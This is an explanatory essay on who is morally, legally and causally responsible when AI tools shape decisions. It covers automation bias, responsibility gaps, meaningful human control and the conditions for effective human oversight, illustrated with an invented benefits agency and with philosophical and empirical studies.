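# Responsibility and reflection in AI-mediated decisions: keeping people answerable when tools shape choices

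## How an AI tool shapes a decision, and who takes part in it

An AI-mediated decision is one that a person or organisation makes using output from an AI system. The output may be a risk score for a defendant, a shortlist of job applicants, a suggested diagnosis or a draft letter refusing a benefit. A person usually still signs the decision, but the people who built the software and the organisation that bought it and fitted it into its procedures have already influenced what the signer saw and could easily do. If the decision harms somebody, all of them contributed to it, and it can be hard to tell who should answer for which part.

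Researchers who study AI-mediated decisions take most of their terms from moral philosophy and law. Much of their evidence about how people behave when a machine advises them comes from experiments and interviews.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People use the word "responsible" in at least four ways and often mix them up in disputes about AI. Many writers on the subject start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinctions, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts to AI systems. Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a job or position. Legal responsibility is liability, the duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty for a harm. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise.

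A small case shows how these differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. We can add that the button had no label, and that a manager who knew about the danger had the job of labelling it and briefing new staff but never got round to it.

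John and the manager are both causally responsible for the broken arm, and strictly speaking so is Mary, because she was standing there. Porter and colleagues deliberately define a cause broadly, as any necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Being a cause carries no blame by itself. The manager is responsible by role, because the label was the manager's task. The company may well be liable, since in common-law countries an employer can be liable for the wrongs of its employees ("vicarious liability"). The moral blame seems to belong mostly to the manager, because John had no way of knowing what the button did.

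Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but never sufficient for both moral responsibility and liability. Liability needs an exception because, as *What's my role?* (2024) points out, someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, for deserving blame after falling short of some standard.) The manager owes Mary an explanation, even if it clears everybody. Accountability is always owed to somebody, and the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, recommends asking to whom a person or organisation is responsible, as well as for what.

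An AI system can be a cause of an outcome, and engineers can assign it tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Some philosophers dispute parts of this, but it is the standard position. So when a system gets a decision wrong, an inquiry also has to look at the people who built it, installed it and acted on its output.

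### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Porter and colleagues take control to mean that the person could practically have chosen not to cause the harm, for example because nobody was coercing them. They take knowledge to mean that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

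The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the knowledge condition into awareness of four things: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. John lacks the first because he believes he is switching on a light. But suppose that a sign above the button reads "Caution: activates treadmill" and he has not looked at it, or that he threw away the instruction booklet he received on his first day. Then his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think culpable ignorance does not excuse, or at least not completely.

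Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for harm they do through ignorance, which matters for anyone who works with software they only half understand. Michael Zimmerman argues that we can blame someone for their ignorance only if it traces back to an earlier act they knew was wrong. Such acts are rare, so if he is right, a great many people who do harm through ignorance are blameless. His opponents, whose view is more common, reply that it is enough if the person could and should have found out. If an official has never asked how often her software is wrong, Zimmerman would blame her only if she knew it was wrong not to ask, while his opponents might blame her simply because she could have found out.

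Not all philosophers accept that control and knowledge are separate conditions for responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list several who treat knowledge as part of control, and a few who deny that there is any distinct knowledge condition. The dispute changes little for most practical purposes, because if knowledge is part of control, an ignorant person still lacks something that responsibility requires.

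### How a tool changes a choice

An AI tool first influences a decision before anyone looks at the case. For example, it selects some insurance claims for inspection and lets the others through, or marks one region of a scan. A reviewer (a user whose job is to approve or reject the output) can correct a bad selection only in the cases that reach her.

Ranking is milder, because every item remains available. But people usually stop reading before the end of a long list, so an item in position 200 may as well be absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the ordering of search engine results as an example of technology affecting what people get to see.

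A scoring tool reduces many facts to one number. Judges in several American states have made parole and sentencing decisions using scores that estimate the chance of reoffending. In 2016, a civil society organisation examined the scores of 7,000 defendants and reported that they predicted reoffending poorly and appeared racially biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether those findings were correct, but emphasises that the judges in the investigation did not fully understand how the probabilities were calculated, partly because the method was a trade secret. A judge in that position keeps full formal control over the sentence, but she knows less about the basis for it and is less able to defend it in her own words.

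Unlike a score, a recommendation proposes an action, and the user has to make an effort to depart from it. How much effort depends heavily on the organisation. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. Doctors received suggestions and made the final decision themselves. Bank staff had to explain to customers the approvals and refusals made by an automated loan system. In management, schedules and hiring recommendations became the expected course, whatever their official status. The sample is too small to show how common each arrangement is, but the interviews show that workers can be held accountable for decisions they had no power to make, as bank staff were when they had to justify the system's refusals.

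At the far end, a tool can remove options altogether. An alcohol lock, for example, prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. A more consequential example is the software that issues decisions on student loans, social benefits or speeding fines in a number of countries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such automation has moved discretion from the officials who meet the public to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. If an official at the counter has almost no opportunity to change the result, as may happen, she fails the control condition however well she understands the case. Even these tools do not fully determine what people do. Some drivers, for example, used an air pump to get past early alcohol locks.

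Even AI tools that only draft or summarise text can affect a decision, as a near miss reported in *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The paper draws on interviews about AI in British public services, held between June and August 2025 with 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals. One interviewee described a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different" from what the assessment contained. The social worker noticed the error when she read the summary. The interviewee said that if she hadn't, the person concerned might not have got the right care plan.

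People can still check a wrong score against the file, but a wrong summary can replace the file in practice, because summaries are meant to be read instead of the original. A colleague who picks up the case a month later may have no reason to look further. Still, this is one second-hand anecdote, with no detail about what the summary got wrong. It shows how the harm could happen, but not how often it does.

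A larger study suggests that the case is not isolated. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities about AI tools that transcribe and summarise meetings. Local Government Lawyer reports that many of them had saved time, but that the Institute warned councils were not fully assessing risks such as bias and "hallucinations" (invented content). *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that opinions varied widely on accuracy and on who was responsible for oversight. Social workers have a stake in settling these questions, since the Institute warned that errors in AI-generated case notes could bring them "professional or legal repercussions" (*Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, Professional Social Work Magazine).

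### Automation bias

The near miss did no harm because someone compared the summary with what she knew. People do not always do this. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system despite contrary evidence. It produces commission errors, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the user overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm.

In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two other American warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because they believed that its automated Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they themselves lacked.

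Measuring how an AI tool changes a decision requires knowing what people would have decided without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. Twenty-eight practising experts, 25 of them pathologists, each looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells belonged to the tumour. They first did this alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an estimate from a real AI model on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

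Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true value. Suppose a sample contains 18 per cent tumour cells. An expert who first estimates 20 per cent, then sees an AI estimate of 40 and changes her answer to 30, has gone from right to wrong by following the AI.

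In the second round, 28 experts each assessed 20 images, producing 560 estimates. In 67 of these, the expert had switched to the AI's side of the cutoff. The switch corrected an initial mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report these 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. The AI also reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Estimates can move closer to the truth on average even when more of them cross the cutoff in the wrong direction than in the right one.

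The experts gave up a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the resulting errors were larger with it, averaging 28 points rather than 19. This comparison is only descriptive, because 38 cases were too few for the statistical tests. Experts with more years in the profession relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, which is somewhat worrying if one hopes that confident experts are checking the AI's advice independently.

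The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start and so had no correct answer to give up. The rate must have been higher among the cases where an expert was right and the AI was wrong. But the figure may also overstate the AI's effect, because no group repeated the task without the AI. Estimating tumour percentages by eye is notoriously unreliable, so some of the 38 reversals may just be the same person judging the same image differently two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues do find that the experts' final estimates moved systematically towards the AI's, which got almost as much weight (0.44) as the experts' own first answers (0.55). That weight may be somewhat inflated too, because the AI's estimate and an expert's fresh look both track the true percentage.

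The experiment also covers only commission errors. Every expert looked at every image, so none could be overlooked just because it was not flagged. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that future work test remedies such as cognitive forcing, a design step that makes users think before accepting an AI output.

### Four parties to one wrong decision

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 400 are irregular, for instance because the claimant has failed to declare some income. Its AI tool flags 600 claims a month as suspicious. Three caseworkers share the flagged claims, about 200 each, and decide in each case whether to suspend payment.

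| Invented agency, one month | Irregular | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 320 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,280 | 9,400 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The tool helps caseworkers find irregular claims. Of the 600 claims it flags, 280 are irregular, whereas 600 claims picked at random would be expected to include about 24. Still, fewer than half of the flags (47 per cent) are right, because irregular claims are rare. The tool wrongly flags only one in thirty of the claims that are in order, but there are 9,600 of those, so it produces 320 wrong flags.

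A caseworker who suspended payment on every flag would therefore be wrong more often than right. Together, the three caseworkers could make 320 of these commission errors a month. The tool also misses 120 irregular claims. The agency has built this omission into its procedure by having caseworkers open only flagged files, so they could not catch these claims by paying closer attention.

In this invented case, one of the 320 is a claimant who does seasonal work and has declared every payment correctly. Four parties had a part in the decision to suspend her money.

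The designer is the company that built the tool. It trained the model on old cases in which a sudden jump in income often went with undeclared work, and did not check how the model treats people whose income jumps every summer. The deployer is the agency, which uses the tool in its decisions. It chose the score above which a claim is flagged and assigned three people to handle 600 claims. The user is the caseworker. She opened the file, saw the warning at the top about unexplained income, did not scroll down to the payslips that explained it, and suspended the payment. The affected person is the claimant, who supplied the data and will miss her rent.

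All four are causally responsible, even the claimant, whose truthful declaration set off the flag, so causal responsibility does little to establish who should answer for the decision. Their roles required the designer to test the tool on the kinds of people it would be used on, the agency to judge whether it suited its claimants, and the caseworker to examine the file. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be achievable in practice with the support available. The caseworker's may not have been, depending on how long a file takes to examine and what else she has to do. Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed about services for children with special educational needs described this sort of "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing the AI lacks the authority or the ability to act.

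Liability is less clear. The agency may have to answer for its caseworker's negligence, as the fitness centre did for its manager's. It is harder to predict whether the designer is also liable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that harms from AI are hard to trace to specific design choices and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The designer may be two firms, one that made the underlying model and another that built the product around it.

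Moral responsibility depends on how much control and knowledge each party had, and in this case both were unevenly spread. The designer could have found out how the tool treats seasonal workers, but it knows nothing about this claimant. The agency controls the threshold and the staffing, and it could learn from its own closed cases that most flags are wrong. The caseworker makes the final decision on the payment. But if nobody has told her that 320 of the 600 flags are mistaken, she may reasonably treat a flag as strong evidence, and she may also become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator blamed for a system over which they had little control. The claimant knew exactly where the money came from, but nobody asked her. There may be no single party who had enough control and knowledge to deserve the blame for what happened to her, which philosophers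 call a responsibility gap.

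## Whether anyone can fairly be held responsible

An organisation can name a person to answer for its AI-mediated decisions, but that person is a scapegoat if there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no one can fairly be held responsible for a bad decision. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether AI creates such gaps, and an organisation needs at least a provisional answer before it names anyone.

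### Machines that nobody can predict

The dispute goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who should be held responsible for machines that learn. He thinks responsibility is fairly easy to assign for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for how she uses a machine that works as specified, because she could learn from the manual how it would behave. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but he can fairly blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

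Matthias's argument that learning machines are different has roughly four steps:

1. Responsibility for an outcome requires knowledge and control.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it follows while it is in use.
3. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does, and there is no better candidate.

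One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually be as short as possible overall, but it could not have predicted this wait. Better engineering could not remove all such mistakes either, because the system learns by trial and error.

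Matthias accepts that there have always been losses for which nobody is responsible. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we do not blame the technician steering it from Earth with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and society bears the loss. He worries that such cases will multiply as people come to depend on learning machines, which he thinks it is unrealistic to give up.

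The second step does not establish the third for many of the tools that organisations buy. Designers often train a model once and leave it fixed until the next version. If the invented benefits agency's tool is like that, the designer or the agency could have tested it on old claims from seasonal workers. Matthias would point out, correctly, that a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so engineers have to find out by testing, and no set of tests covers every combination of facts. But the untested combinations leave a much smaller responsibility gap.

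He also allows, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. This point deserves more than a footnote, because people have full control over whether to sell or install an unpredictable machine. The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which could presumably make such choices differently.

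### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. No malfunction or confused order caused the attack. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

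Sparrow, quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fairly we can blame the people who designed it or ordered its use. The weapon itself cannot be held responsible, in Sparrow's view, because we cannot punish it. We could still hold the commanding officer responsible, but then she would sometimes have to answer entirely for actions she had no control over.

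Sparrow combines this with the condition that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He regards this condition as the least respect we owe an enemy, and thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already spreads responsibility over many people, and that we can settle within that chain who answers for a robot.

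A benefits tool has no ends of its own, so the part of Sparrow's argument that depends on the machine's autonomy does not apply to it. But his condition on just war may have a civilian counterpart. A state that stops someone's rent money arguably owes her a person who can answer for the decision. If a tool typically left nobody able to answer for such decisions, the agency would have a reason not to use it, even if it saved money.

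Sparrow admits that requiring a human operator to approve every attack avoids the problem for the time being. He doubts the requirement will last, because the pressures that make armies want autonomous weapons, including the rising tempo of battle, also push them to remove the operator. An agency with three caseworkers and 600 flagged files a month faces similar but milder pressure.

### Many hands

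Even when each machine is predictable, it can be hard to find anyone to answer for a computer system. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. The main one is the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a system that none of them seems to be the one who should answer for it. The other three are that engineers treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, that people blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) quotes an earlier article in which Nissenbaum wrote that anyone looking for someone to hold accountable finds "an intricate web of causes and decisions".

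The claimant in the invented agency could run into all four barriers. The caseworker says the system flagged her. The designer says every model makes some errors and refers her to a disclaimer in the licence. A dozen other people each made a small contribution and have never heard of her.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, denies that there is a responsibility gap merely because many people contributed to a harm. It uses the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not put lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were morally responsible for the disaster, but it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them had.

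Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, are less reassuring. They regard the problem of many hands as a source of gaps in blame that existed in bureaucracies long before machine learning. In a complicated enough organisation, each person may have a legitimate excuse. Their view fits an office where everyone does a task reasonably well and the result is still bad, while the earlier view fits the ferry, where people neglected obvious tasks.

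It makes little difference to a claimant who cannot pay her rent whether nobody is responsible or she just cannot find out who is. The distinction matters much more to the agency, because clear roles and good records can help people find out who did what, but cannot make someone blameworthy who is not.

### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow focus mostly on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can also create gaps in other kinds of responsibility, each with its own causes. The invented agency could have all of these gaps.

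Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap in blame a *culpability gap*. Suppose the tool flags a claim because of an odd combination of address, bank and payment dates that no reasonable test would have covered. The designer tested the tool carefully, the agency studied the results, and the caseworker read the whole file and found nothing to contradict the flag. The claimant has wrongly lost her money, and nobody deserves blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if such excuses become common, people will have less incentive to take care and victims will be less likely to be compensated. In the seasonal worker's case, by contrast, the designer left out an obvious check.

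Moral accountability, in their sense, is the everyday expectation that people can explain their reasons to one another, whether or not anyone is trying to assign blame. When the claimant rings to ask why her payment has stopped, the caseworker can say only that the system found unexplained income. The caseworker made the decision but cannot explain it, which is a *moral accountability gap*.

Public bodies also owe explanations to forums such as courts and parliaments. Shifting discretion to programmers and contractors can open a *public accountability gap*, because the public seldom sees their work. A parliamentary committee might ask why the agency flags 600 claims a month rather than 300, and the managers might only be able to refer it to a supplier that keeps its scoring method secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite similar real cases from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*,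 in which private contractors could not or would not disclose why the welfare systems they ran for some American states had failed.

Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. An *active responsibility gap* arises when people do not realize that this is their job, or realize it but lack the ability or motivation to do it. The designer's engineers might believe that fairness to seasonal workers is the agency's responsibility. The caseworker might know that she should read the payslips but still stop at the warning because her manager counts closed files.

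Separating the gaps is useful because a remedy for one can leave the others open. If the software displayed the factors behind each flag, the caseworker could explain more on the phone, but the mistake might still have been one that nobody could have foreseen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that blame does not always require an explanation of how the software works. A manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough is culpable for that decision, even if the car's software is opaque.

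Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap and considers the gaps in accountability and active responsibility more urgent. People who rely heavily on automated advice may stop feeling that the outcome is theirs. They are then less ready to explain it and less aware that others may rightly hold them to account. If that is right, an agency could establish who was to blame for every error and still have staff who do not think of the decisions as their own.

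### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves propose designing for *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It applies to the whole arrangement of software, staff and procedures, and has two conditions.

*Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The software need not grasp those reasons, because the people who work with it can. At the invented agency, the fact that a claimant has declared all her income is a strong reason not to suspend her payment, but the payslips in the seasonal worker's file had no effect on the decision. The agency could test for tracking by processing pairs of claims that differ only in whether the file contains a good explanation. If it suspends payment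 at least as often when the explanation is there, tracking has failed.

*Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may rightly hold her to account for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. The caseworker does not know the tool's error rates, while an engineer at the firm that designed it may know them but never have thought of himself as answerable to claimants. Neither meets the condition, so the agency has to train or appoint someone who does.

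The idea explains rather well why a signature on a decision is not enough. It also widens the search for people who should answer for the decision. After an Uber car in automated mode, with a human operator on board, ran over a pedestrian, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticized the legal process for relying on a narrow notion of control. Tracking would mean considering the roles of the company and the regulators too.

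But the conditions are vague about how much someone must understand for her knowledge to be "sufficient", and about whose reasons the system should track when they conflict. For example, a minister may want the agency to stop doubtful payments quickly, while claimants want it to ask first. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say their proposal needs further development. As it stands, it is more helpful for planning an arrangement than for deciding whom to blame after one has failed.

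### Did people choose the risk?

A more direct reply to Matthias is that people who cannot control a machine can still choose whether to use it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car then, but she is responsible because she knew she might have a seizure and decided to drive anyway. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, even though he cannot know when or where. Khomkhunsorn argues that Matthias seems to require full and direct control, whereas partial or indirect control may be enough for responsibility.

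According to the chapter, a gap in responsibility still remains if the consequences really were unforeseeable. This makes it important how specific the foresight has to be. The agency could have known that some valid claims would be flagged without knowing that seasonal workers in particular would suffer. If that general knowledge is enough, the agency is morally responsible for all 320 wrong flags, however carefully it tested the tool, and moral responsibility begins to resemble liability without fault. Requiring specific knowledge would reopen the gap whenever testing missed something. The sensible standard is probably somewhere in between, with people responsible for the kinds of error they had good reason to look for. Those include errors affecting seasonal workers, because seasonal work is common.

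The agency can also control the consequences of errors without predicting each one. It could have told caseworkers to ring claimants before suspending their benefits. In Matthias's lift example, nobody could intervene before the executive missed his meeting, but most benefits decisions can wait a day for a phone call.

The chapter names the user as the most obvious person to blame, meaning someone like the commander who decided to deploy the weapon. At the agency, the managers who bought the tool made the equivalent decision. The caseworker is more like the soldier in the chapter who orders a strike based on information from a drone that turns out to be defective. The soldier is still responsible for killing the wrong person, but less so than if he had used a pistol.

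### Would a gap be so bad?

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the best-known version of this view, by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we tolerate this. Simpson and Müller think we can tolerate AI on the same terms, provided its failure rate is as low as technology allows and it minimises both the total risk and the risk to each person.

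Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an agreed meaning of reasonable care. Engineers know what it means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturers, programmers and users together. They also fear that "as low as technology allows" leaves engineers to judge their own work. Courts no longer rely exclusively on doctors' opinions of acceptable practice, partly because those opinions sometimes favoured the profession.

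These are fair objections, but Simpson and Müller's condition about each person is quite demanding. Suppose the invented agency's tool wrongly flags the same seasonal workers every summer. Even if its overall error rate were low, the workers could fairly complain that the risk keeps falling on them, which someone on a collapsing bridge usually cannot.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers a different reason not to worry, based on what blame is for. If its purpose is to prevent a repetition, a programmer may be able to repair the system without anyone being a candidate for punishment. If its purpose is to affirm the victim's dignity, the chapter suggests other ways to do that, such as a funeral. Both points seem right, but somebody has to notice that the system needs repair and feel obliged to arrange it, so a gap in blame is tolerable only if someone takes that active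 responsibility. And affirming the dignity of a claimant who has lost a month's rent would have to include repaying the money and admitting that the agency was wrong.

Another reply is that the word "responsibility" causes the trouble because it lumps together duties, blame, liability and the obligation to give reasons. On this view, we should ask narrower questions, such as whether the designer had a duty to test the tool on seasonal workers, whether the manager is to blame for not asking, and whether the agency owes the claimant compensation. Each question can be answered once we know enough about the case. A gap in responsibility appears only if we imagine that the software acted and then look for someone to hold responsible for its action.

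Asking narrower questions helps, but it does not eliminate the culpability gap, because sometimes the answer to every question about blame will be no. Defenders of this view could say that such a case is a harm without a culprit, like an accident in which a careful driver hits someone who has run into the road. Matthias could agree and repeat that he is worried about how many such cases there will be.

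### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze grants that perhaps nobody deserves blame when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that some people still have to respond to it. Suppose a small child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they did not pour the gravy. If they merely blamed the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

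Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's behaviour *moral entanglement*. People are morally entangled with someone or something when it is unclear where their own agency ends and its behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and judge when the training is complete. Those who deploy a system are entangled with it too, because they choose how to use it. When it does harm, they should do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation and change the system.

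Goetze presents this as an improvement on rules that lawyers or professional bodies impose from above. Such rules can ensure that someone bears the consequences, but they do not show why it should be that person. Professional codes in computing are also weak, because a member expelled from an association can keep working in the field, whereas a finding of malpractice can stop a doctor from working.

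On Goetze's account, the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which suits parents better than software engineers. An engineer who works only to pay the mortgage surely owes the claimant no less than a colleague who is devoted to the job. The account is more convincing for companies and agencies, which can refund money and repair models long after a particular engineer has left. Taking responsibility also risks becoming an easy substitute for finding fault. A designer that apologises to seasonal workers still has to explain why it did not test the tool on them.

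### Blaming the machine

Most philosophers refuse to hold the AI system itself responsible, even if everyone else has an excuse. The reasons Porter and colleagues list from the literature include its inability to act otherwise and its lack of sentience, consciousness and understanding. Goetze adds that blame is partly meant to make wrongdoers acknowledge the moral reasons they ignored. An AI system is not sensitive to such reasons, so blaming it is futile.

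A minority takes the idea more seriously. Thomas Hellström, whom Goetze discusses, suggests that systems that learn from rewards and penalties may be sensitive to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that this is closer to retraining a dangerous dog, and that it leaves open what the developers should answer for. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers the case for punishing the robot itself. Others limit the claim to legal responsibility. Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for it in *From coder to creator*, and a 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the idea of "electronic personhood".

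Machines may someday be fit for moral responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a thought experiment in which a scientist gradually replaces all of someone's neurons with chips that do the same work. If the person could still feel pain, then being made of silicon would not rule out feeling pain. The chapter claims only that we should not dismiss the possibility, and it notes that feeling pain would not be enough for moral responsibility, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold them responsible.

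Companies are legal persons and have no feelings, so arguments about consciousness do not refute the legal proposals. The better objection, at least for a benefits agency, is practical. The tool has no money, so people or companies would have to pay any compensation, and it cannot justify the decision to the claimant. A list of the factors that raised her score explains what caused the flag, but she wants to know why anyone thought those factors were a good enough reason to stop her rent. A chatbot could write her a fluent justification, but someone at the agency would still have to decide whether to stand by it.

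### What a deployer should do

The head of the invented agency cannot wait for philosophers to agree. If she finds Matthias convincing, she should avoid tools that keep learning while in use unless she can keep retesting them, and she should expect public money to cover some losses that are nobody's fault. If she extends Sparrow's condition to benefits, she should first ask who could answer for a wrongful suspension, and keep the tool out of suspension decisions if nobody could.

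If she thinks instead that knowingly taking a risk is enough for responsibility, she should have the managers write down, before the tool goes live, which errors they expect and what they will do about them. Whoever approves the launch answers for those errors. On Simpson and Müller's view, she should set a limit on wrong flags, overall and for groups such as seasonal workers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would insist that she not let the supplier set it. Those who distrust the word "responsibility" would have her replace "responsible for the AI" in job descriptions with what each person must test, explain or correct.

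Meaningful human control calls for a trial with altered claims and a named person who knows the tool's error rates and accepts the role. Goetze's view applies mainly after a mistake. The agency should ring the claimant, apologise, pay what it owes and explain what happened, without waiting to find out who was at fault. It should also expect the designer to help.

She could do most of these things together. The positions conflict mainly over tools whose errors no reasonable testing would reveal. Sparrow's condition would count against using them wherever a mistake can leave people unable to pay their rent, while Simpson and Müller would permit them if the risk was as low as possible for everyone. None of the positions supports naming the caseworker, who neither chose the tool nor knows its error rates, as the only person answerable for suspensions.

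## Testing what the human reviewer contributes

An organisation that keeps a person in an AI-mediated decision usually assumes that she makes a difference to it, and it can test this assumption before launch. The head of the invented benefits agency could take old claims whose true status investigators have already established, have her caseworkers process them with the tool, and count how many of its mistakes they correct. She would not learn from the count why they missed the others, so it helps to begin with what a reviewer needs to catch a mistake.

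### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. With a factory robot, this may require a stop button. With a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard the recommendation. If the stop button is broken, or if nobody in the office acts on what she enters, she has only a *pseudo-choice*, a choice in form only, because no available option could change the outcome for the better. She still has causal power when an option is merely unattractive, such as using a working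 stop button to halt a whole production line for fun.

*Epistemic access* means the reviewer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it, even if she is unsure of much else. *Self-control* means she can decide on a course of action and follow through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack it because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could have full control and excellent information, and use both to disadvantage applicants of colour.

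The caseworker in the invented agency can stop a suspension, so she has causal power. She is weaker on the rest, because she does not know how often the tool is wrong and is under pressure to close files.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Their account of responsibility is close to the usual requirement of control and knowledge, but it makes no exception for culpable ignorance. Under it, an official who never asked how often her software is wrong would not be responsible for the errors she misses. This matters little for testing, because she will miss those errors whether or not she is responsible for them.

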